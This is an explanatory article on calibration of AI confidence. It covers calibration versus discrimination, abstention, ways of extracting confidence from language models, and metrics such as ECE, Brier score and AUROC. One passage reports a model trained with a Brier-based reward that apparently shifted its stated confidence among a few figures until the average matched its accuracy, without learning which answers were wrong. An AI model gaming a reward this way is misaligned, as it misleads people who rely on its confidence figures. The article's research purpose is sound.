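# AI confidence, accuracy and the need for near-perfect reliability

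## What calibration is and why accuracy alone is not enough

Calibration is the agreement between how confident an AI system is in its answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and reports 90 percent confidence in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the answers will be right. If only 70 are right, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and anyone who planned for 10 errors will have to deal with 30.

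Accuracy is the share of all cases a system gets right, which is 70 percent in this example. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the system reports in its output, as a number or in words such as "almost certainly". The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 20 percentage points. A system is overconfident if the gap is positive and underconfident if it is negative. Underconfidence is the safer fault, but it leads people to spend time re-checking work that was fine.

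A calibrated system's confidence matches its accuracy at each level of confidence, so 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be right. A system that is ten points overconfident on hard questions and ten points underconfident on an equal number of easy ones has no gap between its average confidence and its overall accuracy, but it is miscalibrated on both kinds of question.

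Many of these systems are language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. It produces a sentence such as "I am 90 percent sure" in the same way as any other sentence, so finding out whether the 90 means anything requires measurement.

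*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with accuracy in eleven language models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions and asking for a probability each time. Mean confidence was 88 percent and mean accuracy was 79 percent. On one of the six sets, the same models were both overconfident and underconfident. They were given a person's sex and current age, and asked to guess the age at death and estimate the chance that the guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2 percent, while the true figure, based on official life tables, was 9.6 percent. For a margin of twenty years, their average estimate was 80.5 percent and the true figure was 92.0 percent. The models were more confident when the task was easier, but the difference in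 their confidence was much too small.

A user who sees no figure at all has to judge from the prose, and the prose can mislead. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with its usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even where the extra length brought no extra accuracy. (These researchers use "calibration gap" in another sense, for the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence.)

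### The origin in weather forecasting

Meteorologists studied this problem long before language models existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau compared forecast probabilities of rain with how often it then rained, citing articles on the subject from as early as 1906. He introduced the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they really believe. He also warned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Someone who lives where it rains three days in ten can forecast a 30 percent chance of rain every day and be perfectly calibrated without indicating which days are more likely to be wet.

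### Two systems with the same accuracy

The umbrella problem also applies to AI systems. For example, an office might test two programs that read the amount due from scanned invoices. Each program reads 950 of the same 1,000 invoices correctly, so both are 95 percent accurate. They differ only in the confidence they report for each reading.

| | Confidence | Readings | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
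| System A | 99 percent | 900 | 890 | 10 |
| System A | 60 percent | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| System B | 95 percent | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

A clerk using System A can check just the 100 readings at 60 percent confidence. This catches 40 of the 50 errors, and the clerk can let the other 900 readings through if the office can tolerate 10 errors among them. With System B, the clerk can't tell which readings are more likely to be wrong. A random check of 100 readings would catch about 5 errors, and catching 40 would take about 800 checks. If the office cannot accept a 5 percent error rate, somebody has to check every reading, and the program may save little or no work. According to Michael and colleagues, people who don't know when a model needs checking must either watch it constantly or remove it from their work altogether.

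Neither accuracy nor calibration distinguishes these two systems. System B gives every reading 95 percent confidence and is right 95 percent of the time, so its calibration is perfect. System A's calibration is nearly perfect, since it is right on 98.9 percent of the readings it gave 99 percent confidence and on exactly 60 percent of those it gave 60 percent.

A system can be calibrated without having discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the simplest example, a system that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. The paper describes the difference between calibration and discrimination as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong.

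Confidence scores can be well calibrated yet fail to rank right answers above wrong ones, or the reverse. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows this with two answers, one right and one wrong. If both get a confidence of 50 percent, calibration is perfect, but the scores don't help tell which answer is right. If the right one gets, say, 90 percent and the wrong one 80, the scores rank them correctly but are poorly calibrated, because the mean confidence is 85 percent and only half the answers are right.

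Poor discrimination seems the worse of the two faults. If System A had put 70 percent on its 900 good readings and 20 percent on the other 100, those numbers would be far too low, but an office that kept records for a month would learn how often readings at each figure were correct and could relabel them. Relabelling wouldn't help the office tell System B's reliable readings from its unreliable ones, because System B gives every reading the same figure.

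In real models, calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones often don't rise and fall together. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which a model's confidence was much the same for its right answers as for its wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of a confidence figure: the model's own statement, its behaviour (how far its answers agree with one another) and a reading of its internal state. The average distance between confidence and accuracy was 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, differences small enough to be chance. Yet the behavioural figure did more than twice as well as the stated one at sorting answers into groups of differing accuracy. The pooled calibration comparison calls for some caution because the three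 figures covered partly different questions, but anyone choosing among them on calibration alone would have had no reason to prefer the most informative one.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database.) They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer service and a set of general assistant tasks, and had each model rate its own confidence after finishing. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. One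 reading is that the models' confidence ratings have improved faster at matching their average success rate than at picking out their failures.

### Declining to answer

The system can do the sorting instead of a person by abstaining, which means declining to answer or act, usually so that a person or another system decides. An office could set System A to hand over every invoice on which its confidence is below 90 percent. It would then answer 900 of the 1,000, so its coverage, the share of cases it answers, would be 90 percent. Its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, would fall from 5 percent to about 1.1 percent. Setting a threshold doesn't help with System B, because any threshold up to 95 percent lets every reading through, leaving the error rate at 5 percent, and any higher threshold stops them all.

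Abstention loses correct answers even for System A, which had correctly read 60 of the 100 invoices it hands over. How many are lost depends on discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If one right and one wrong reading are picked at random, System A has higher confidence in the right one about 87 times in 100, counting ties as half. That is higher than most of the published results Yona and colleagues collected for language models on factual questions, which were mostly between 70 and 85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25 percent error rate and a figure of 71. To bring errors down to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. At 85 it would still withhold about 28 percent, and the loss became negligible only from 95 upwards. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers drew the simulated confidence scores,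 but the example shows that even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to reach a low error rate.

Two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly, so a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of the questions and gave wrong answers to 75 percent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent and gave wrong answers to 26 percent. Coverage was therefore 99 percent for o4-mini and 48 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini, and selective risk was about 76 percent and 54 percent, respectively.

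The second of those comparisons matters because a model that abstained on half the questions at random would lose half its correct answers along with half its errors, leaving its selective risk unchanged. The newer model abstained on more than half the test but gave about as many correct answers as the older one. This suggests that it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, though it isn't proof, because the two are different models. More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong, an error rate nobody would accept from a reference work.

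Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy will not get so close to 100 percent that confidence stops mattering, because no system could find some answers, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. Larger models and web search do not help in these cases. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, each gave a different wrong answer. The chatbots should have admitted they didn't know or asked for the context.

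OpenAI concludes from this that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is partly right, but it assumes that the model will be uncertain whenever it would otherwise be wrong, which Yona and colleagues doubt. They conjecture that language models may be unable to separate truths from errors perfectly, in which case some wrong answers will always come with high confidence.

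Even a system whose confidence works well gives a few wrong answers with high confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, found that a system called Jev made 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers on which its confidence was at least 97 percent, and 5 among 862 in English. That error rate is below 1 percent, better than the 3 percent that 97 percent confidence implies, and would satisfy most offices. But a 97 percent threshold would still have let through all 11 wrong answers. If nobody can eliminate the errors, how many of them can a system's confidence reveal before anyone acts on them?

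## How a confidence figure is obtained from a model

Researchers get a confidence figure from a language model in five main ways, which can produce widely different figures for the same answer. The method partly determines how many errors the figure can reveal.

Suppose someone asks a model which city the Australian parliament met in in 1920, and the model answers "Canberra". The right answer is Melbourne, since parliament didn't move to Canberra until 1927. The table gives a confidence figure that each method might attach to this wrong answer. The figures are invented to show how the methods work, and their order doesn't mean one method is better than another.

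| Method | Confidence in "Canberra" | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 78 percent | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | 95 percent | Text | A few more tokens |
| Agreement among ten answers | 60 percent | Text | Nine more answers |
| Self-verification | 70 percent | Token probabilities, or text in a cruder form | One short query |
| Internal probe | 35 percent | Activations inside the model | Training on labelled questions |

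With a threshold of 75 percent, this error would pass if the confidence figure came from the token probability or the model's stated confidence, but not if it came from any of the other methods.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

A model computes a probability for each token as it writes an answer, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate a confidence figure without running the model again. Suppose the model writes "Canberra" as two tokens, "Can" with a probability of 0.62 and "berra" with 0.99. Multiplying them gives 0.61. Every extra token lowers the product, which penalizes long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens, this is the square root of the product, which is 0.78 here. The choice of formula changes the figure by 17 percentage points in this example.

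The main weakness of this figure is that it gives the probability of a particular wording, while the user wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. "Canberra", "In Canberra" and "It met in Canberra" make the same claim but split the probability among them. Another difficulty arises when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the written reasoning concludes that the answer is Canberra, that word is almost certain to appear in the final line, so its probability is high even if the reasoning was poor.

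### A number or phrase in the answer

The simplest method is to ask the model for both an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, the model might write "Canberra" and "95". This works with any model and adds only a few tokens.

One weakness is that models use very few different numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidence values over the whole set, and it gave exactly 95 percent for more than half of the sentences. This leaves few possible thresholds for rejecting answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6 percent of the answers left the rest 97.9 percent accurate. To reach 98 percent,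 an operator would have had to reject 39.7 percent, because there was no threshold in between.

One method combines the confidence figure a model states with the token probabilities for its digits. If the model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 0.8 chance of being 9 and a 0.2 chance of being 8, the tens contribute the weighted average of 90 and 80, which is 88. If it gave the second digit a 0.9 chance of being 5 and a 0.1 chance of being 0, the units contribute 4.5, and the figure becomes 92.5. In a test on film reviews, this method produced 630 different confidence values instead of eight. By rejecting 28.1 percent of the answers, an operator could reach 98 percent accuracy on the rest.

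The remedy improved discrimination much less, from 66.1 to only 67.0 percent across four classification datasets. As with the invoice programs, 50 percent is no better than chance. The finer confidence scale gives more thresholds to choose from but hardly any more information about which answers are wrong.

Phrases such as "I think" or "almost certainly" have to be turned into numbers. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to score how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared that score with the share of 20 further answers that supported the claim. Across 19 models, answers given without instructions about uncertainty often scored close to 1 for decisiveness even when the 20 further answers disagreed widely. Asking the models to express uncertainty helped somewhat, though no single wording worked best for all of them. The second model's scores matched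 human judgement only roughly, with a correlation of about 0.67 on short answers.

Stated confidence may not measure correctness at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence, without mentioning any later task. Each model then saw its answer and chose between sending it to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models answering without extended reasoning, the numerical ratings predicted this choice much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in discrimination was 20 points for the ratings and about 2 for token probabilities.

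If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict almost perfectly whether it answers, however well or badly that confidence tracks the truth. Kumaran tested this by removing from stated confidence whatever it shared with token probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, but its relationship to correctness fell to near chance. So asking a model for a confidence rating and then letting it decide whether to answer doesn't give an operator two independent checks.

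### Why comparisons of the two disagree

In Kumaran's tests, token probability discriminated better than stated confidence, scoring 62 to 80 percent against 51 to 68 percent. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-32B on classification, with 62 percent for token probability and 66 percent for stated confidence. The models and tasks differ, but such disagreements may also come partly from the measurement itself.

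Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probability of the same answer after two different texts. One was the bare question followed by "Answer:", and the other was the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and a probability. They kept everything else fixed, including the answer's stated confidence and whether it was marked right or wrong. They ran this test on all 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions.

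For the same answers, the average token probability was 15 percent after the bare question and 73 percent after the original prompt. An operator could largely correct for this change of scale by moving the threshold, but the ranking of the answers also changed. The discrimination of token probability rose from 57 to 76 percent, while that of stated confidence stayed at 70 by design. Stated confidence would therefore seem better than token probability at finding errors to a researcher who used the bare question, but worse to one who used the original prompt.

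The effect on calibration was just as large. Kim and Kang measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Changing the preceding text shifted the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the 0.304 difference after the bare question. The method with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases unlikely to be due to chance.

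Most of the effect came from the instruction to give only a short guess. The request for a probability made little difference to the ranking. A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so "Canberra" is an improbable first word whichever city the model would go on to name. Multiple-choice questions fit this explanation, since the model has to reply with a letter in any case. On those questions, the average shift in discrimination was only about 4 points, and which method discriminated better never changed.

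The main tests used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), although the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion. The tests covered short answers in English and did not include closed models or written reasoning. Within those limits, the results mean that an operator should choose a threshold under the same prompt that the deployed system will use, because a cut-off of 70 percent that suits one prompt could reject nearly everything under another.

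### Agreement among repeated answers

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers when asked the same question several times. The confidence in the original answer is the share of these answers that agree with it. If six of ten answers name Canberra, three name Melbourne and one names Sydney, the confidence in "Canberra" is 60 percent.

Answers to an open question rarely use the same words, so they have to be grouped by meaning, usually with a second model. Liu and colleagues checked that step on 160 examples and found that confidence figures based on the second model's judgements had a rank correlation of 0.98 with figures based on their own. Grouping also solves the problem of token probability being split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It met in Canberra".

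Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers are across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p log p over all groups. With logarithms to base 2, the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 1.3 bits. Ten answers that all meant the same would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give about 3.3. The entropy is calculated for the question rather than for a particular answer, so it would still be about 1.3 if the system had answered "Melbourne".

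Sampling can reveal an error when the answers differ, but not when the model repeats the same error each time. If training has led the model to associate the Australian parliament strongly with Canberra, all ten answers may name Canberra even when that is wrong, giving a confidence figure of 100 percent.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers is also expensive, and drawing fewer answers to save money makes the figure coarser. Liu and colleagues drew 20 extra answers for each question, though they note that ten are generally enough. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four, so the figure could take at most four values. Its discrimination was 57 percent, compared with 66 percent for a single stated number, and it cost more than twice as much. Its ranking also depended on how they plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Agreement ranked first of five methods when they joined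 the few available points with straight lines, and last when they drew steps between them. The steps are correct because the straight lines include thresholds that an operator can't choose.

That result is for classification, where answers don't need to be grouped by meaning. In the comparison of three confidence sources described earlier, which used other kinds of questions, agreement among answers was more than twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

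### The model's verdict on its own answer

Self-verification adds a second query that gives the model the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability that the reply starts with the token "True", divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.56 and "False" 0.24, the confidence is 0.56 divided by 0.80, or 70 percent.

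Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether self-verification is worth the extra query. The study used five small open models and two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It compared self-verification with two confidence figures computed from the tokens of the answer options. One averages the tokens' log-probabilities, and the other adds them up, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The study measured coverage, the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate at or below 10 percent. Self-verification had its strongest results with Qwen2.5-7B.

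| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC: discrimination | ARC: coverage | TruthfulQA: discrimination | TruthfulQA: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged log-probability | 55.5% | 0.9% | 59.3% | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 88.6% | 46.3% | 66.7% | 0.3% |
| Summed log-probability | 75.3% | 33.4% | 74.2% | 11.8% |

On the science questions, self-verification turned a model that could answer almost nothing at that error rate into one that could answer nearly half. On TruthfulQA it improved the ranking a little and the coverage not at all, while the summed log-probability did better with no second query. (The comparison with the sum is slightly uneven, because the sum sometimes picks a different answer.)

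Results for the other models were mixed. Phi-2 and a smaller Qwen model also gained on the science questions, but a distilled DeepSeek model of about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B gained on neither test. Adding self-verification to TinyLlama lowered its discrimination on TruthfulQA from 56 to 36 percent, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones.

Phalod suggests that a model may be able to detect a slip in its reasoning but not a false belief, because it would still hold that belief during the second query. He presents this as an interpretation, since the two tests also differ in other ways. The interpretation fits the Canberra example, where a model that associates the parliament with Canberra has no obvious basis for rejecting that answer when queried again.

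Kim and Kang found a similar weakness when they gave models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On average, the models gave correct answers 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones. They gave the correct and wrong answers the same figure in 46 percent of pairs, and gave the wrong answer a higher figure in 22 percent. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

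### A probe inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula, separate from the model, that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using questions with known answers, so that the total predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Running a probe takes very little computation, but training one requires questions with known answers and access to the model's internals.

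*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier probes could tell true statements from false ones with 60 to 80 percent accuracy. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) describe a related method that disturbs the final layer's activations and estimates confidence from how the model responds.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to investigate why stated confidence is so often wrong. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on questions from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the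 model had begun to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading correlated with the model's actual success rate at 0.80. In the running example, a reading of 35 percent would be the model's estimated chance of getting the question right, taken before it had written "Canberra".

A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and for these two probes it stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's activations contained information about how likely it was to be right, but the confidence it stated was based on something else.

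Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the cosine shows that the two signals are unconnected, but not that a mechanism keeps them separate. The cosine also depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions from the difference between high and low cases, it reached 0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 if the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. Still, Kumaran found a similar separation in two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, where the directions for correctness and for the later decision to answer were roughly at right angles.

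Miao and Ungar then used a technique called steering to match the model's stated confidence to the probe's estimate. They added a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations while the model wrote, which raised or lowered the number it stated. On mathematics problems, they could move Llama's average stated confidence from 45 percent down to 18 or up to 86. For each new question, they took the probe's estimate as the target and chose the amount of steering that would, on average, produce it. In the Canberra example, this would lower the stated 95 percent to about 35.

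The method reportedly cut the calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The detailed results, which cover only the mathematics problems, show a wider range, from 3.4 to 10.6. The error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These figures compare confidence averaged over 50 replies with accuracy over 50 attempts, which is easier to match than the outcome of a single answer. The models are also small by current standards, and the method needs a separate run to obtain the confidence rating.

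It isn't clear how much the steering contributes, because the probe already produces a calibrated number and the published comparison doesn't include that number on its own. An operator who only wants to decide which answers to hold back could probably use the probe directly. Steering matters more if the user will read the model's own statement of confidence.

### When only the text is available

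Many organisations use closed models through a provider's interface, which rules out probes and steering. Sources differ on whether these interfaces return token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among those that don't. But Kumaran used token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested outside Google's Gemini family, including GPT-5, supplied them. Access seems to vary between models and over time, so an operator has to check it for the exact model in use.

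An operator who sees only the model's text can still ask for a confidence figure, measure agreement among repeated answers, or ask the model whether its own answer is true. This last method loses most of its detail in text form, because the operator sees the word "True" but not whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99. Repeating the query recovers some of that detail but uses more compute.

Combining these methods may not be worth the cost. In the classification tests with Qwen3-32B, averaging the stated confidence over four answers cost 6.8 times as much as asking for the label alone, and its discrimination was 68 percent. Asking once for the two most likely labels, with a probability for each, cost 2.3 times as much and reached 69 percent. The second option seems better value, at least for sorting text into categories, but neither would catch errors reliably.

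A confidence figure can also do well on calibration and discrimination yet depend on the wrong things. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that methods that did well on those measures often gave different figures when the prompt was reworded, or nearly the same figure for an answer with a different meaning. An operator can check for both faults using text alone. Confidence in "Canberra" should stay about the same if the question asks where Australia's parliament "sat" instead of where it "met", and should change if the proposed answer becomes "Melbourne".

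## How the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured

Every measure of the gap uses a record of each answer's confidence and whether the answer was right. Suppose a system gives five answers with 0.95 confidence, of which four are right, and five with 0.65 confidence, of which three are right. Its mean confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its calibration gap is 0.10.

### Comparing groups of answers

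A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and plot one point for each bin. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. The ten answers give two points, one at 0.95 confidence and 0.80 accuracy and the other at 0.65 confidence and 0.60 accuracy. Both fall below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. A point far from the diagonal could therefore represent a few answers or thousands.

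The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the points' vertical distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, a is the bin's accuracy and c is its mean confidence. Σ means summing over all the bins. For the ten answers, ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. This equals the calibration gap only because the system is overconfident in both bins, so no errors cancel when the gap is calculated.

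The maximum calibration error is the largest distance in any single bin, which is 0.15 here.

### Scoring each answer

The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because each gives every answer its own penalty and then takes the mean. With c for the answer's confidence and y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the formulas are:

Brier score = mean of (c − y)²

Log loss = mean of −ln(c) for right answers and −ln(1 − c) for wrong ones

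| Answer | Number | Brier penalty for each | Log penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 0.95 | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Wrong at 0.95 | 1 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| Right at 0.65 | 3 | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Wrong at 0.65 | 2 | 0.4225 | 1.05 |
| Mean of all ten | | 0.2125 | 0.66 |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score, if the true chance of being right is p and the system reports c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c equals p.

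The Brier score and log loss differ most at very high confidence. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer rises only from 0.980 at 0.99 confidence to 0.998 at 0.999, while the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9 and is infinite at a confidence of exactly 1. Log loss is therefore better at distinguishing a system that is wrongly 99 percent sure from one that is wrongly 99.9 percent sure, but a single such error can dominate the result.

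### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

None of these scores isolates discrimination. The usual measure of it is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, which was about 0.87 for the System A invoice program. With ties counting half, the formula is:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer in 3, and the two are equal in 10. Counting each tie as half gives a score of (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. Random confidence figures would score 0.50 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

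The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that would pass at each possible threshold. The area under it equals the formula's result.

Half credit for ties matters for language models because they often state the same few confidence figures. Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that counts only the wins. Applied to the ten answers, it gives 8/21, or 0.38, which looks worse than chance even though the ranking is better than chance.

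### A system that always reports 0.70

Now suppose the system gives the same ten answers but reports 0.70 confidence for all of them.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2125 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 every time | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Three of the four scores improve, but the system becomes less useful. With the original figures, an operator could hold back the five answers at 0.65 and cut the error rate from 30 percent overall to 20 percent among the rest. No threshold can do this when every answer has the same figure, as with System B's invoices.

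A developer who knows a system's overall accuracy can always get a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by reporting that accuracy as the confidence for every answer. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this trick "absurd" because it discards the information about individual cases that safety-critical uses need. A system that is right 99 percent of the time has an ECE of only 0.01 even if it always reports complete certainty. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low when accuracy is high.

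Something similar can happen unintentionally. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an open model with a reward that included the Brier penalty. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. The researchers think the model shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used figures until the average matched its accuracy, without learning which answers were wrong.

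A study has to report both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score depends on both, but readers can't tell from the score alone which of the two is poor.

### Splitting the Brier score

Meteorologists worked out in the 1970s how to separate the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is Σ (n/N) × (c − a)², the average squared distance between a bin's confidence and its accuracy. Many papers call this term "reliability". Resolution is Σ (n/N) × (a − A)², where A is the system's overall accuracy. It is large when the bins differ in accuracy, so it rewards a system for separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are less likely to be. Uncertainty is A(1 − A), which depends only on how often the system is right.

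| Confidence reported | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.65 | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| 0.70 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.80 or 0.60 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.2000 |

The original system scores worse than the constant one because its miscalibration hurts its score slightly more than its sorting helps. In the last row, the confidence for each group of answers equals the group's actual accuracy, which removes the miscalibration and keeps the benefit of sorting. Dividing the score into these two effects is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise.

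*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* applied the split to 842 questions that each had three confidence figures from small Qwen2.5 models.

| Source of the figure | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
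| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

ECE and Brier score rank the three in opposite orders. The models were right on 28 percent of these questions, and their stated confidence, once converted to a probability, stayed close to that average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 0.50. Agreement among answers was less well calibrated, but it separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to get a better Brier score.

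### Correcting confidence after training

An operator can often correct a model's calibration without retraining it. The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2017 after finding that image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before this conversion. Suppose a model gives Canberra, Melbourne and Sydney logits of 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then 84, 11 and 4 percent. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63, 23 and 14 percent. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident and one below 1 makes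 it more confident, but Canberra remains the most probable option, so the model's answer doesn't change.

The operator finds T as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of labelled cases that played no part in training, and record the model's logits for each case.
2. Choose a value of T, divide the logits by it and compute the log loss of the resulting probabilities.
3. Repeat with other values until the log loss is as low as possible.
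4. Fix that T and apply it to every new case.

The search takes a fraction of a second. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

The method also works on a single confidence figure c, whose logit is ln(c/(1 − c)). For the ten answers, the best temperature T is about 2.07, which turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.65 into 0.57. ECE falls from 0.10 to about 0.02, the Brier score falls from 0.2125 to about 0.200, and AUROC stays at 0.62. A real test would fit T on one set of answers and compute the scores on another.

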